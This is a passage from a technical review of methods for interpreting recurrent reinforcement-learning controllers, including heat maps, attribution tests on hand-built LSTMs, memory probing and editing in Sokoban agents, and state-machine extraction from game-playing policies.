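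Shi, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal-Spatial Causal Interpretations for Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested a heat map in closed loop by using it to mask the agent's input. Their Atari agents received the last four frames and also had a GRU. A separate network learned to mask as much of the frames as possible while keeping the agent's actions and reward predictions nearly unchanged over recorded episodes of 64 steps. The agent then played using only what the mask left visible. Small changes in its actions now altered later frames, so errors could build up. The agent still scored at least as well as with the full frames. Masks trained on separate steps instead of whole episodes also preserved the score, but the agent's behaviour drifted further from the original.

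The researchers used the same agents to study how much past frames matter. Hiding the important parts of any one of the three older frames hardly lowered the score, while hiding those parts in the latest frame lowered it more. When the researchers hid them in the latest three frames together, the agent could barely play. The score reflects the consequences of every altered action, which a heat map for one action can't show.

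Shi and colleagues also trained new agents with different inputs. An agent with a GRU and only the current frame did badly, while one with four frames and no GRU did about as well as one with both. They conclude that agents working from images generally need several frames even if they have a recurrent memory. That seems too general, since Hausknecht and Stone's LSTM learned Pong from single frames, half of them blank. The masks cover only the frames in the current input, so they don't score older events that the GRU may have stored.

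### What the controller appears to optimise

A controller's sensitivity to its inputs doesn't reveal how it trades accuracy against effort, because that also depends on the plant. Porcari, Materassi and Formentin (2025), in *eXplainable AI for data driven control*, infer this trade-off from closed-loop runs. Near one operating point, they approximate the plant by linear equations and search for the cost that the observed actions would minimise. The cost of each step is

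$$x^\top Qx+u^\top Ru,$$

where $Q$ sets the price of errors and $R$ the price of effort.

The memoryless controller above, $u=-0.5x$, is the best rule over a long run if the objective weights squared error 0.8 times as heavily as squared action. If the plant were $x'=x+u$, so that the distance did not shrink by itself, the same rule would be best at a weight ratio of 0.5. The controller and its input heat map are the same in both cases, but the implied priorities differ.

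Porcari and colleagues tested the method on controllers that plan several steps ahead from the current state and keep no memory of earlier measurements, because they knew these controllers' true cost functions. In a system with two variables, the true weights on the errors were 0.3 and 0.1. When the controller planned ten steps ahead, the method recovered 0.265 and 0.112. When the controller planned only five steps ahead, the method found 0.014 and 0.041, which would mean that errors mattered much less and that the second variable mattered more than the first. These weights reproduced the controller's runs better than the true ones did.

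The short-sighted controller therefore behaved differently from what its settings suggested. The recovered cost describes the controller's behaviour and may differ from the goal built into it, as it did here. The method would be harder to apply to an LSTM controller, because its action can vary with its memory even when the plant is in the same state. A cost based only on that state may not capture the difference.

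### Explaining an action by what should follow

Each action also affects the controller's later inputs, so an engineer may want to know what the controller predicted an action would achieve. Many game-playing agents choose the action with the highest *Q-value*, the predicted sum of all future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) splits this sum into a separate prediction for each of the next 40 steps and one for everything later. In the paper's example, a drone can collect four coins one after another or reach a treasure chest worth four points at the end. The Q-value is 3.52 for the coins and 3.26 for the chest, and only the split shows that the coins have the higher value because they come sooner.

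The researchers retrained existing Atari agents, which had no recurrent memory, to predict the rewards expected at different future steps separately. The retrained agents played about as well as the originals, scoring 399 in one run of Breakout, compared with 387 for the original. A gradient heat map for the reward expected at the next step highlighted the ball, while one for the reward expected 40 steps later put more weight on the bricks. A heat map of the whole Q-value would have mixed the two. In Seaquest, comparing two actions showed that firing immediately brought a reward sooner than waiting, with no difference in the expected rewards after that.

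These explanations describe the retrained agent. Many different sequences of rewards add up to the same Q-value, as Towers and colleagues point out, so the original network's output doesn't determine how the Q-value divides into individual rewards. The predictions can also be wrong. An agent may choose an action because it predicts a reward that never comes, in which case the explanation still accurately describes the agent's choice even though it is wrong about the game.

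*What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020) explains an agent's action by the chain of events the agent expected the action to cause, and guarantees that this chain is consistent with the Q-values. In blackjack, it compares the expectations of a well-trained agent with those of an agent that learned from a small, fixed set of experience. Towers and colleagues object that nobody has shown the method scales to complex environments.

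Another approach, which needs no retraining, is to search an agent's past behaviour for similar decisions and show videos of what happened next (Towers, 2025, *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making*). For an LSTM controller, the search would have to compare the controller's memory as well as the measurements.

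## Testing heat maps against known answers and human readers

A heat map is hard to judge when nobody knows how the network reached its output. If the map leaves out an input that seems important, either the map is wrong or the network ignored that input. The cue-and-trigger example avoids this problem because its mechanism is known. In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, Hao (2020) extended the idea to LSTMs that solve complete tasks, setting all the weights by hand instead of training them.

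### LSTMs with hand-set weights

Hao's networks read a string one symbol at a time and then answer a question about it.

| Task | Question | Example | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | Are there more a's than b's? | aaab: yes | One unit counts up for a and down for b |
| Subsequence | Is there an a before a b, a b before a c, a c before a d, or a d before a c? | acb: yes | Seven counters in one network, an automaton in another |
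| Brackets | Which closing bracket has to come next? | [([] : a round one | A stack of unclosed brackets |

All four networks solve their tasks perfectly. Hao applied five methods to them: occlusion, saliency, gradient × input, integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros, and LRP with the signal-take-all rule, which gives the gates no relevance.

The two subsequence networks give the same answers but work differently. In the counter network, four units count the letters, and three more count the b's, c's and d's that complete one of the four pairs. An earlier a opens the input gate of the unit that counts b's that complete a pair, so the a affects the answer only through a gate, as the trigger does. The automaton network erases its cell at every step and writes a new value that records the automaton's state and the latest symbol. Earlier symbols matter only because the old state determines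 which input gates open next.

For the string aacb, the answer is yes because an a comes before the b. Either a would be enough, and the c is irrelevant. The scores below for the counter network follow from Hao's published weights. The last column shows which symbols each method highlights for the automaton network.

| Method | a | a | c | b | Automaton network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.54 | second a, c, b |
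| Saliency | 0 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 1.00 | b |
| Gradient × input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 | b |
| Integrated gradients | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.27 | no clear pattern |
| LRP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.54 | b |

For the counter network, integrated gradients is the only method that highlights just the two a's and the b. Occlusion gives the a's almost no relevance because when it removes one, the other still opens the gate. Gradient × input misses the a's because the gate is saturated, and LRP misses them because they act only through the gate. Saliency highlights the c because another b in that position would also have counted.

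Occlusion also highlights the c for the automaton network, but for a different reason. Replacing a symbol with zeros, which no real string contains, returns this network to its starting state. This erases its record of both a's, so the answer changes whatever symbol was in that position.

LRP failed on the counting task when the counter returned to zero partway through a string. In aabbb, the first four symbols cancel out, and LRP gave all the relevance to the last b. Relevance reaches the earlier symbols only through what is left in the counter, so none reaches them if that remainder rounds to zero. Hao checked this on 1,000 strings by opening the gates less fully. With gate values of about 0.999, the network still made no mistakes, and LRP gave no relevance to the canceled symbols in 22% of strings, compared with 99.8% when the gates were even closer to 1. A trained LSTM with less saturated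 gates may have this problem less often.

On the bracket task, only LRP consistently found the matching bracket, although it also highlighted other unclosed brackets more faintly. All the gradient maps were blank because the candidate was heavily saturated. For integrated gradients, a blank map must be a numerical error, because completeness requires the attributions to sum to the difference between the output and its value at the baseline, which was not zero here.

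### Different maps for the same answer

One defence of the methods is that the two subsequence networks work differently, so their maps should differ too. When the automaton network reads the final b, it erases its cell and writes a new value, so a map that highlights only the b correctly shows where the cell's content came from. But it does not help readers find the symbols that the answer depended on.

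Hao measured this with a deletion test. For each of 100 random strings where the answer was yes, Hao removed the symbol with the highest score, drew a new map, and repeated this until the answer was no. Both networks give the same answer to every string, so they share the same best order of removal. The table shows how much of the string each method had to remove.

| Method | Counter network | Automaton network |
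|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 47.5% | 94.9% |
| Occlusion | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| LRP | 64.3% | 96.0% |
| Gradient × input | 65.7% | 96.0% |
| Saliency | 97.8% | 96.0% |

The best possible result was 42.7%, and removing symbols at random gave 96.1%. On the automaton network, every method except occlusion performed about as poorly as chance.

Hao also tested the defence on networks with the same mechanism, where a difference in mechanism can't explain a difference between maps. In the counter network, a setting $u$ controls how strongly each symbol drives the candidate, $\tanh(ux)$. Raising $u$ from 0.7 to 8 doesn't change the counters or the answers, but it makes the gradient × input map for the string accb blank.

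Hao found that the integrated gradients maps also differed between $u=8$, 16 and 64, although the three networks are nearly identical. This is weaker evidence against the method than it seems, because $u$ only multiplies the inputs and exact integration would give almost the same scores for all three, about 0.50 for the a and 0.27 for the b. The differences must come from approximating the integral with a limited number of steps. At $u=64$, nearly all the change in the output happens in the first 5% of the path, where evenly spaced steps can easily miss it. An analyst can detect this error by checking whether the scores add up to the total change in the output.

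A weakness of hand-set weights is that a trained controller's weights may not resemble them. Hao's gates are almost perfectly open or shut, while many gates in a trained LSTM take values in between. The counters are more realistic, since earlier research had found that LSTMs trained on similar tasks learn to count with their cell units.

### Deleting inputs and randomising weights

A deletion test also works on a trained network, but its results are harder to interpret. Hao could remove any symbol and still have a valid string, whereas removing a controller's measurements can create unrealistic inputs. The test also checks only the order of the scores. Occlusion did best on the automaton network even though its map for aacb highlights the irrelevant c.

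A more basic test is whether the map depends on what the network has learned. If the map stays much the same after the analyst replaces the trained weights with random ones, it can't be explaining the trained network. *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) reports this test on heat maps for agents that play Pacman. The maps came from a version of LRP that follows only the strongest contributions through the image layers. The researchers randomised the network one layer at a time, starting from the output, and compared the new maps with the originals over 1,000 game states.

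The maps changed, but not enough when only the last layers were random. Those layers turn the image's features into a separate value for each action. Huber and colleagues conclude that their maps don't distinguish well between actions, so a map for "left" might look much like one for "right". They also warn that passing the test is only a minimum requirement, because a map can depend on the weights and still be wrong.

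An LSTM's gradient maps would probably pass a weight-randomisation test too easily. Small random weights put the forget gates near 0.5, which leaves about a millionth of the gradient on the direct path after 20 steps. If the trained gates were near 0.99, randomising them would darken the early columns whether or not the original map was right. Randomising only the action layer and leaving the memory unchanged would be more informative.

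The measure of similarity matters too. Huber and colleagues found that the structural similarity index, a common measure for images, stayed fairly high because all the maps had many zeros in the same places. *What about the Latent Space?* (2023) suggests using only the index's structure component for time series, because the other components are meaningful only for images.

### Planted signals

In a planted-signal test, researchers generate the data themselves and so know which inputs carry information. Ismail and colleagues used this approach in their 2020 benchmark. In comments published by NeurIPS (2020), a reviewer objected that six of the seven kinds of dataset were really images with one axis treated as time, and suggested using data from processes that evolve over time. The objection matters for controllers because their successive measurements depend on each other much more than the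 squares of an artificial box do.

A planted signal also shows where the information is, but not which part of it the network used. Suppose a signal covers ten steps and any two of them are enough to identify it. A network that reads only two can be right every time. A faithful map would leave the other eight dark, and the benchmark would count them as misses. Hao's networks don't have this problem, because their weights show what they use.

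### Signals that no single step carries

Some properties of a signal, such as its frequency, don't belong to any one moment. A robot's knee passes through 30 degrees in both a fast and a slow walk, so the stride frequency can't be determined from a single reading. *Post-Hoc Saliency Methods Fail to Capture Latent Feature Importance* (Schröder, Zamanian and Ahmidi, 2023) tests whether heat maps can explain a network that relies on such a property. Each artificial series is a sum of sine waves. In some datasets the class depends on a short pattern inserted into the series, and in others on the frequency, phase or amplitude of the main wave.

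Schröder and colleagues applied integrated gradients, KernelSHAP and two related methods to LSTMs and convolutional networks. The methods could highlight an inserted pattern, but they gave no interpretable picture when the class depended on a property of the whole wave. In the extended paper, the researchers report the same problem in real data from machine maintenance.

The LSTM's accuracy determines how much each test shows. It classified 97.5% of series correctly by frequency and 99.8% by amplitude, so it had learned those signals. Its accuracy for phase was only 51.6%, about the same as guessing, so an uninformative map may be correct there, as with the early block in the 2019 experiment on fading gradients.

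*Time series saliency maps* gives a clearer example, using a small convolutional network built by hand. One filter lets through waves below 2.5 hertz, the other lets through those above it, and the network compares their strengths. For a 1 hertz wave, integrated gradients produces a map with regularly spaced bright points. The map may be correct, but readers would find it hard to tell from it that the network measures frequency.

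The paper's remedy is to compute the attributions for the parts of the signal that mean something to the analyst. Let $T$ be a reversible transformation, such as one that turns a series into the strengths of its frequencies, and let $z=T(x)$. When these values are real numbers, the score for component $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}^{T}_{i}=(z_i-z'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial\,(a_T\circ T^{-1})}{\partial z_i}\,d\alpha,$$

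where $a_T$ is the action, $z'$ is the transformed baseline, and the gradient is taken along the straight line from $z'$ to $z$. The network still receives the ordinary series, because $T^{-1}$ turns the components back into one. The paper also derives a version for complex numbers, which the usual frequency transform needs. In the example, the new map has a single bright bar at 1 hertz. Its scores add up to the same total as those of the original map.

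A plain frequency map covers the whole recording, so it can't show when a frequency mattered. A controller may respond to a sudden knock as well as to the rhythm of its gait. *On the Necessity of Multi-Domain Explanation* (2025) argues that one kind of map may miss some of what a network uses, and illustrates this with artificial time series that contain short patterns, dominant frequencies or both.

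Some methods, such as *TF-LIME* (2025), score regions of time and frequency together. TF-LIME did better than gradient and perturbation methods on artificial signals. This advantage is expected on data whose classes differ in time and frequency, so it may not carry over to a controller. In an earlier test on artificial sine waves, *Explainable AI Algorithms for Vibration Data-Based Fault Detection* (2022) found that every method it examined was only partly successful.

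If a series' heat map is uninterpretable, Schröder and colleagues also suggest comparing the series with a similar one from another class. In their tests, such pairs made differences in a wave's height and phase easy to see. For a controller, the equivalent would be a similar stretch of driving or walking in which it chose a different action.

### How steady should a map be?

Even when researchers don't know the right answer, they can measure how a map changes from one moment to the next. In *A Quantitative Evaluation Framework for Temporal Explainability in Echocardiographic Video Segmentation*, Noh and Chan (2026) did this for networks that outline the heart's left ventricle in ultrasound videos. Some of the networks contained a ConvLSTM, an LSTM whose states are grids of image features. They made the maps with Grad-CAM, which weights a layer's activations by their gradients.

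Their main measure is the average correlation between consecutive maps $H_t$ and $H_{t+1}$:

$$C=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\mathrm{corr}(H_t,H_{t+1})$$

The other three measures are how far the map's centre of brightness moves, how much of the brightness falls inside the ventricle, and how much the brightest fifth of one map overlaps with that of the next. The table shows two of the measures for frames eight apart.

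| Where the map comes from | Correlation | Movement of the centre (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the ConvLSTM | 0.123 | 20.0 |
| Directly after the ConvLSTM | 0.238 | 15.1 |
| Near the output of the same network | 0.930 | 1.5 |
| Near the output of a network without memory | 0.904 | 2.1 |

Noh and Chan say that these measures can't distinguish an unstable explanation from a real change in what the network is processing. A method that produced the same map for every frame would have a correlation of 1 without explaining anything. The network without memory also scored 0.904, so steady maps are not evidence that a network uses the past.

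The rows also differ in what their maps explain. Directly before and after the ConvLSTM, each of the five maps covers a different input frame but explains the same output. Near the output, Noh and Chan ran the network five times, so each map explains the outline for a different frame. All five outlines are of the same ventricle, so their maps are likely to be similar. The low correlations in the first two rows may only show that the network uses different frames differently, which is expected of a network with memory.

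A sudden change in a controller's heat map can be correct. In the worked example, the trigger causes a jump, and a measure that rewards steadiness would penalise a map for showing it.

### Moving the bricks in Breakout

Readers usually use a heat map to support a claim about behaviour, such as that an agent playing the video game Breakout aims the ball at a gap in the wall of bricks. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, looked for such claims in 90 papers on deep reinforcement learning and found 46 based on heat maps, in 11 of the papers. Forty proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three of the 46 came with further experimental evidence.

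Atrey and colleagues recommend stating each claim so that an experiment could refute it. For Breakout, the claim is that the bricks are bright on the heat map because the agent has learned to recognise a gap and moves the paddle to send the ball there. If so, the gap should be bright wherever it appears. The researchers used a version of the game in which they could move objects directly, so the altered screens were normal game images, without the blurred or blanked patches that perturbation methods create.

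One test reflected the wall of bricks so that the gap was on the other side, and another reflected the ball and paddle as well. The bright area of the heat map did not follow the gap in either test, which refutes the claim that the agent aims at gaps wherever they are.

The test doesn't show that the original map was unfaithful. An agent that nearly always opens a gap on the same side may have learned to use only gaps on that side, and a faithful map would then change when the gap moved. The test is therefore better for checking what people conclude from a map than for checking the map itself.

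The agents were convolutional networks without an LSTM. An LSTM controller would still remember the original scene if only the current one were changed, and it might react to the mismatch. The researchers would have to reflect the whole episode from its start, so that the memory also came from the reflected game.

### Comparing a map with where people look

*On the Road to Clarity* (Roshdi, Petzold and colleagues, 2024) compares an LSTM's heat maps with estimates of human attention. The LSTM receives a compressed image of what a simulated pedestrian sees, along with the pedestrian's movements, and predicts the next image. It is not a controller. The researchers used LRP to score the numbers in the compressed image. They then changed each number slightly to find which pixels it affected most, and gave those pixels that number's score.

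They measured agreement with *normalised scanpath saliency* (NSS). Let $R(p_i)$ be the map's brightness at the $i$th of $N$ points where a person looked, and $\mu_R$ and $\sigma_R$ the mean and standard deviation of the brightness over the whole map. Then

$$\mathrm{NSS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{R(p_i)-\mu_R}{\sigma_R}.$$

A score of 0 means the points people looked at were no brighter than average, and a score of 1 means they were one standard deviation brighter. The LSTM's maps scored 0.53 over a 400-frame street-crossing scene, and their correlation with the attention maps was 0.46. Suppose a tenth of a map is bright and the rest is dark. It would score 0.53 if about 26% of the points people looked at fell on the bright part, where 10% of randomly chosen points would fall.

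The human attention maps in this comparison were predictions from a separate network, and nobody recorded where people looked in these scenes. The network was trained to predict where drivers look, but the images showed a pedestrian's view, which Roshdi and colleagues acknowledge as a drawback. A low score could therefore come from an error in the attention network or from the difference between driving and walking.

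Even with recorded gaze, agreement between the gaze and the map would show only that the map is plausible. Suppose the LSTM predicts the next image mostly from the edge of the pavement, while people watch the cars. A faithful map would highlight the edge of the pavement and score badly, while a method that ignored the LSTM and highlighted every car would score well. People also look at things for reasons unrelated to predicting the next image, such as avoiding an accident.

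The maps were more useful for examining a mistake. When the researchers changed part of the compressed image to make a car appear, the LSTM sometimes predicted a cyclist instead. LRP highlighted the car's region even before the car was visible in the decoded image. This suggests which part of the input was involved, but the researchers already had direct evidence of that part's effect because they had changed it themselves.

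### What readers learn about an agent

A faithful map can also fail to help anyone. Huber and colleagues tested this with people who had to judge Pacman agents from short videos. These agents had no recurrent memory, so the study concerns heat maps of game screens, not of the past.

Some participants saw videos of situations that were likely to come up in play. Others saw important situations, chosen by how much the agent's action mattered. The researchers defined the importance of a state $s$ as the gap between the agent's predicted future rewards for its best and worst actions:

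$$I(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

The selection also avoided showing several similar situations. Within each group, some participants saw the videos with LRP heat maps over the game, and others saw the videos without them. All participants then had to decide which of two agents played better and describe an agent's strategy.

Participants who saw the important situations did significantly better on both tasks. Adding heat maps made no significant difference in most cases, but there was some evidence that they helped participants recognise what information an agent used.

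Part of the reason may be that the heat maps barely distinguished one action from another, as the randomisation test had shown. They could therefore show where the agent's information came from but not why it turned left instead of right. The study also tested raw heat maps without further explanation, and people might learn more if the maps had labels or if they received some training in reading them.

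Readers of an LSTM controller's heat maps would have a harder task, since they would have to connect an action with inputs from many steps earlier. Choosing important moments could also help them, because each action has its own input map. But the importance formula is based only on the present decision. In the worked example, it might select step 20, when the trigger arrives, and a short video of that moment would leave out the cue nineteen steps earlier.

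## Intervening on memory and extracting state machines

A bright row in a memory heat map may suggest that one of a game agent's units stores whether the agent has seen the green armour. An analyst can test this by writing "seen" into the memory of an agent that has seen no armour and watching what it does next. Editing one stored fact in this way can show what the controller uses that fact for, while shrinking the whole cell state by 1%, or switching the memory off as the maze robot's engineers did in one run, shows only that the controller uses its memory. As another check, the analyst can replace the continuous memory with a short list of discrete states and read the result like a flow chart.

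### Reading a fact and rewriting it

Before editing a fact, the analyst has to find where the network stores it. The usual tool is a linear probe, a classifier that learns to predict a label from recorded memory values $h$. It computes a score $w_k\cdot h$ for each class $k$ and picks the class with the highest score. To make the memory register class $k$, the analyst pushes it in the direction of $w_k$.

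Suppose the LSTM in the cue-and-trigger example had a second unit, $d$, that always equalled the cell state $c$ but had no connection to the action. The heat map would show identical rows for $c$ and $d$, and a probe could read the cue perfectly from either. In an episode without a cue, writing 0.397 into $c$ after step 19 would produce the usual action of 0.353 at step 20, while writing it into $d$ would change nothing. A successful edit is therefore evidence that a unit affects the action, which neither a bright row nor an accurate probe can provide.

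The edit may still put the memory into a state it never reaches on its own. Writing 3 into $c$ gives an action of 0.97 at step 20, where a real cue produces at most 0.353. An edit can also change the action through a pathway that is normally inactive. Suppose the action had an extra term, $\max(0, d-c)$, which is zero in every real episode because $d$ equals $c$. Writing 0.397 into $d$ alone would then raise the action by 0.377, much as a real cue does, although $d$ never contributes to the action in a real episode.

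*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that three common editing methods all pushed the network's internal values away from their natural distribution, even when the edit changed behaviour as intended. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) calls this shift harmless if later computation ignores it, and pernicious if it produces the intended behaviour through a pathway the network otherwise never uses. In a trained network, nobody knows beforehand which edits will succeed through pathways the network normally uses.

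Copying a memory state from another episode, instead of constructing one, ensures that the network can reach the state, but it may not fit the measurements at the start of a new episode. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026), the researchers started episodes with a memory state that the network had reached after settling on a solution. The typical time to settle fell from about 250 steps to 50, but returned to about 250 when they randomised only the dimensions that a correlation analysis had singled out.

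A probe can also fail when the LSTM still holds the information. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) examines an LSTM drone controller after a temporary override of its actions. If a probe trained on uninterrupted flights does worse after the override, the LSTM may have lost the information or may have stored it in a different form. Fitting a separate probe to the interrupted flights helps distinguish these cases.

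### Plans in a Sokoban agent

The most detailed work of this kind concerns agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agents have three convolutional LSTM layers, which run three times before each move. Each layer has 32 channels. Each channel has a value for every square of the board, so an analyst can draw it as a map.

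Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict, for each square, in which direction the agent would next push a box off it and from which direction the agent would next step onto it, with "never" as a possible answer to both. Each probe received only the 32 cell-state values at one square, but did far better than a probe that received the board. Including the eight neighbouring squares hardly helped, so the agent seems to store each part of the plan at the square it concerns.

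The researchers drew the probes' outputs as arrows on the board. The arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Successive maps showed these routes growing forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and sometimes changing when a route turned out to be blocked. Unlike input heat maps, these maps show what the agent is likely to do next. Each map covers a single moment, so changes over time are visible only by comparing maps.

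Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent followed these routes by building levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's "never" vector to the cell state along the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table compares these edits with random vectors of similar size, over 200 levels of each type.

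| Edited layer | Agent's route | Random vectors | Box's route | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors succeeded about 30% of the time in five of the six comparisons, although their results varied widely. Part of the edits' success may therefore come from disturbing the plan for the short route. The box's route in layer 3 is the best evidence that the content of the edit mattered, because random vectors almost never worked there.

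Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, used hard levels that nobody had designed for the test. Their probes read both the hidden state and the cell state. To raise a probe's score to a chosen value $\alpha$, they made the smallest change to the memory that would do so:

$$h' = h+\frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert^2}\,\max(0,\;\alpha-p\cdot h)$$

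Here $p$ is the probe's vector for the desired direction. If the score is already above $\alpha$, the memory stays as it is. The intervention also sets the scores for the other directions to zero.

A high decoding score is a poor guide to whether an edit will work. The probe for box directions scored 86.4 out of 100 on a combined measure of precision and recall, and the agent's behaviour followed 49.3% of the edits. The probe for the agent's own directions scored 72.3, but behaviour followed only 7.1% of the edits. A probe for which box the agent would move next scored 74.2, and behaviour followed 5.5% of the edits.

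Some failed edits specified a push that would have left a box stuck. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, the success rates rose to 82.5% for boxes and 20.7% for the agent. Strong edits sometimes made the agent act at random. Once the editing stopped, the agent usually returned to a better plan. The researchers suspect that the memory at other squares still contradicted the edit, which would make this another memory state that the network never reaches by itself.

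### Reading the plan without a probe

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) showed that the plan can be read directly from the hidden state. The researchers inspected all 96 channels by hand and labelled 59 as path channels. A high value at a square in a path channel means that a box or the agent will move from that square in a particular direction. Editing the box channels changed the agent's action as intended 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for the earlier probes. Editing the agent channels did so 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the probes. The researchers conclude that the probes had given weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan, like unit $d$ in the constructed example.

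Edits to four channels that hold the next action worked 99.7% of the time. But the action layer reads these channels directly, so editing them is close to choosing the action for the agent. This result is therefore weaker evidence about long-term memory than the lower success rate for box channels.

To test whether the agent relied on stored information, the researchers erased each chosen channel's previous value and recomputed the channel from the current observation. This removed what the channel had stored but kept what the agent could see. The experiment with 12 units of the Doom player could not separate the two. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the share of solved levels by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference.

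The activations over time also show how the network postpones a planned move. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel holds the second move while activity for the first keeps the short-term channel's input gate closed. When the first move is complete, the gate opens and the second move passes into the short-term channel.

This agent carries its plan from step to step mainly in the hidden state. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the previous cell state with its average at the start of each step, performance fell by 21%. Doing the same to the forget gate reduced performance by less than 3%, while averaging the hidden state left the agent unable to solve any level. Multiplying the forget gates would therefore be a poor measure of how long the agent remembers its plan.

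Bush and colleagues nonetheless steered their agent by editing its cell state. The two groups trained separate networks, which may store plans differently. Or the edits may work because they pass into the hidden state, even if the agent normally carries most of its plan by another route. The success rates alone don't show which explanation is right.

The channel labels are approximate too. A linear combination of board features and future moves had a correlation of 66.4% with the values of the box channels. The correlation was 48.0% for channels that combine several directions, and 40.2% for the 21 channels the researchers could not label.

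All these experiments, like a memory heat map, require access to the network's internal values, but probes also need labels. In Sokoban the labels are very easy to get, because the record of each game contains every later move. The wheeled loader has no sensor for the engaged gear, so to probe its LSTM for the gear, engineers would have to add a sensor or find another source of labels.

### Replacing the memory with discrete states

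Extracting a state machine doesn't require concepts labelled in advance. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, extracted machines from game-playing agents whose memory was a GRU with 32 units. They trained a small network to compress each memory vector into a code whose components were all −1, 0 or 1, and to reconstruct the vector from that code. A second network did the same for the features of the observation. They inserted both networks into the agent, so that its observation features and memory had to pass through the codes.

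Each distinct memory code is a state. The researchers ran the agent and recorded which state followed each combination of state and observation, and which action the agent took. They then merged states wherever doing so would not change the machine's behavior.

In three artificial tasks with known solutions, this procedure recovered the smallest correct machine in 11 of 12 settings. The table gives the results for Atari games, with ranges over four code sizes.

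| Game | Original score | Machine's score | States before merging | States after | Observations after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 | 10–12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26–49 | 24–33 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 | 79–119 |
| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 | 27–30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 | 27–35 |

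Before further training, the Breakout agent scored only 25 to 85 with the codes in place. The researchers then trained the altered agents to match the original ones' action probabilities, which helped but did not close the gap. Part of the remaining error arose because the state machine never pressed the fire button after clearing the first board, a rare but important step needed to continue the game. Because of the further training, the machine also describes a modified controller rather than the original one that a heat map describes.

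In Freeway, the agent always moved up. In Bowling, it ignored the screen and followed a fixed sequence of actions. In the Pong machine, the current observation alone determined the next action, so Koul and colleagues concluded that the agent did not need its memory.

The conclusion about Pong is less secure than it looks because the games were deterministic. Suppose an agent counts its steps and alternates between left and right while the screen shows 1, 2, 3, 4. The same record would fit an agent without memory that goes left on odd numbers and right on even ones. The Pong machine had about 380 states and 370 observations before merging, so most observations may have occurred in only one state. In that case, merging would produce a machine without memory even if the agent had been counting.

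### A second look at the same games

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) found in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* that merging states can hide how an agent works. They kept the full machine and shortened only the drawing, for example by replacing a sequence without branches with a single arrow. The states left in the drawing were the decision points, where the observation determines what comes next.

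The Boxing machine had 1,274 states and no decision points, so the agent was following a fixed sequence. Merging reduced the machine to 19 states, all of them decision points. The merged machine uses observations only to keep track of its place in the sequence, although it seems to respond constantly to the opponent.

Danesh and colleagues also removed branches one at a time, keeping each removal if the score did not suffer. In all seven Atari games they tested, this eliminated every decision point without lowering the score. One of the Pong machines had originally chosen between three loops at the start of each round. The ball's starting position differed very slightly between odd and even rounds, and the choice of loop made no difference to the score. But integrated gradients, with the observation from another branch as the baseline, highlighted the ball and the tips of the paddles, which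 could easily lead a reader to conclude that the agent was planning its shot.

This pruning shows that the agent could have ignored the observation without losing points, but the agent may still have used it. The heat map may have correctly identified which pixels determined the branch while misleading readers about why they mattered. A fixed sequence also works only because these games unfold the same way every time, which a robot's environment does not.

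The extracted machines used observations more in control tasks with random variation. For balancing a pole on a cart, the method produced a readable machine with four states and two decision points, and the score stayed at 500. For a simulated moon lander, one machine still had 184 decision points and 1,387 states after pruning. Atari games with added randomness resulted in large machines that the researchers could not easily analyse.

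Neither study tested an LSTM. Danesh and colleagues repeated their work with agents trained with a newer algorithm that normally uses an LSTM, but replaced the LSTM with a GRU to keep the comparison consistent. An LSTM would need codes for its cell state as well as its hidden state.

### Machines from LSTMs that read strings

In *Knowledge extraction from the learning of sequences*, Chraibi Kaadoud, Rougier and Alexandre (2019) extracted state machines from an LSTM in a simpler setting, where the network had learned to predict the next letter in strings from an artificial grammar. They clustered the patterns of the memory cells' eight outputs and treated each cluster as a state. With more than 50 clusters, the machines accepted 70% to 100% of valid strings, and with more than 100 they accepted at least 85%. These figures cover only valid strings, so a machine that accepted every string would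 score 100%.

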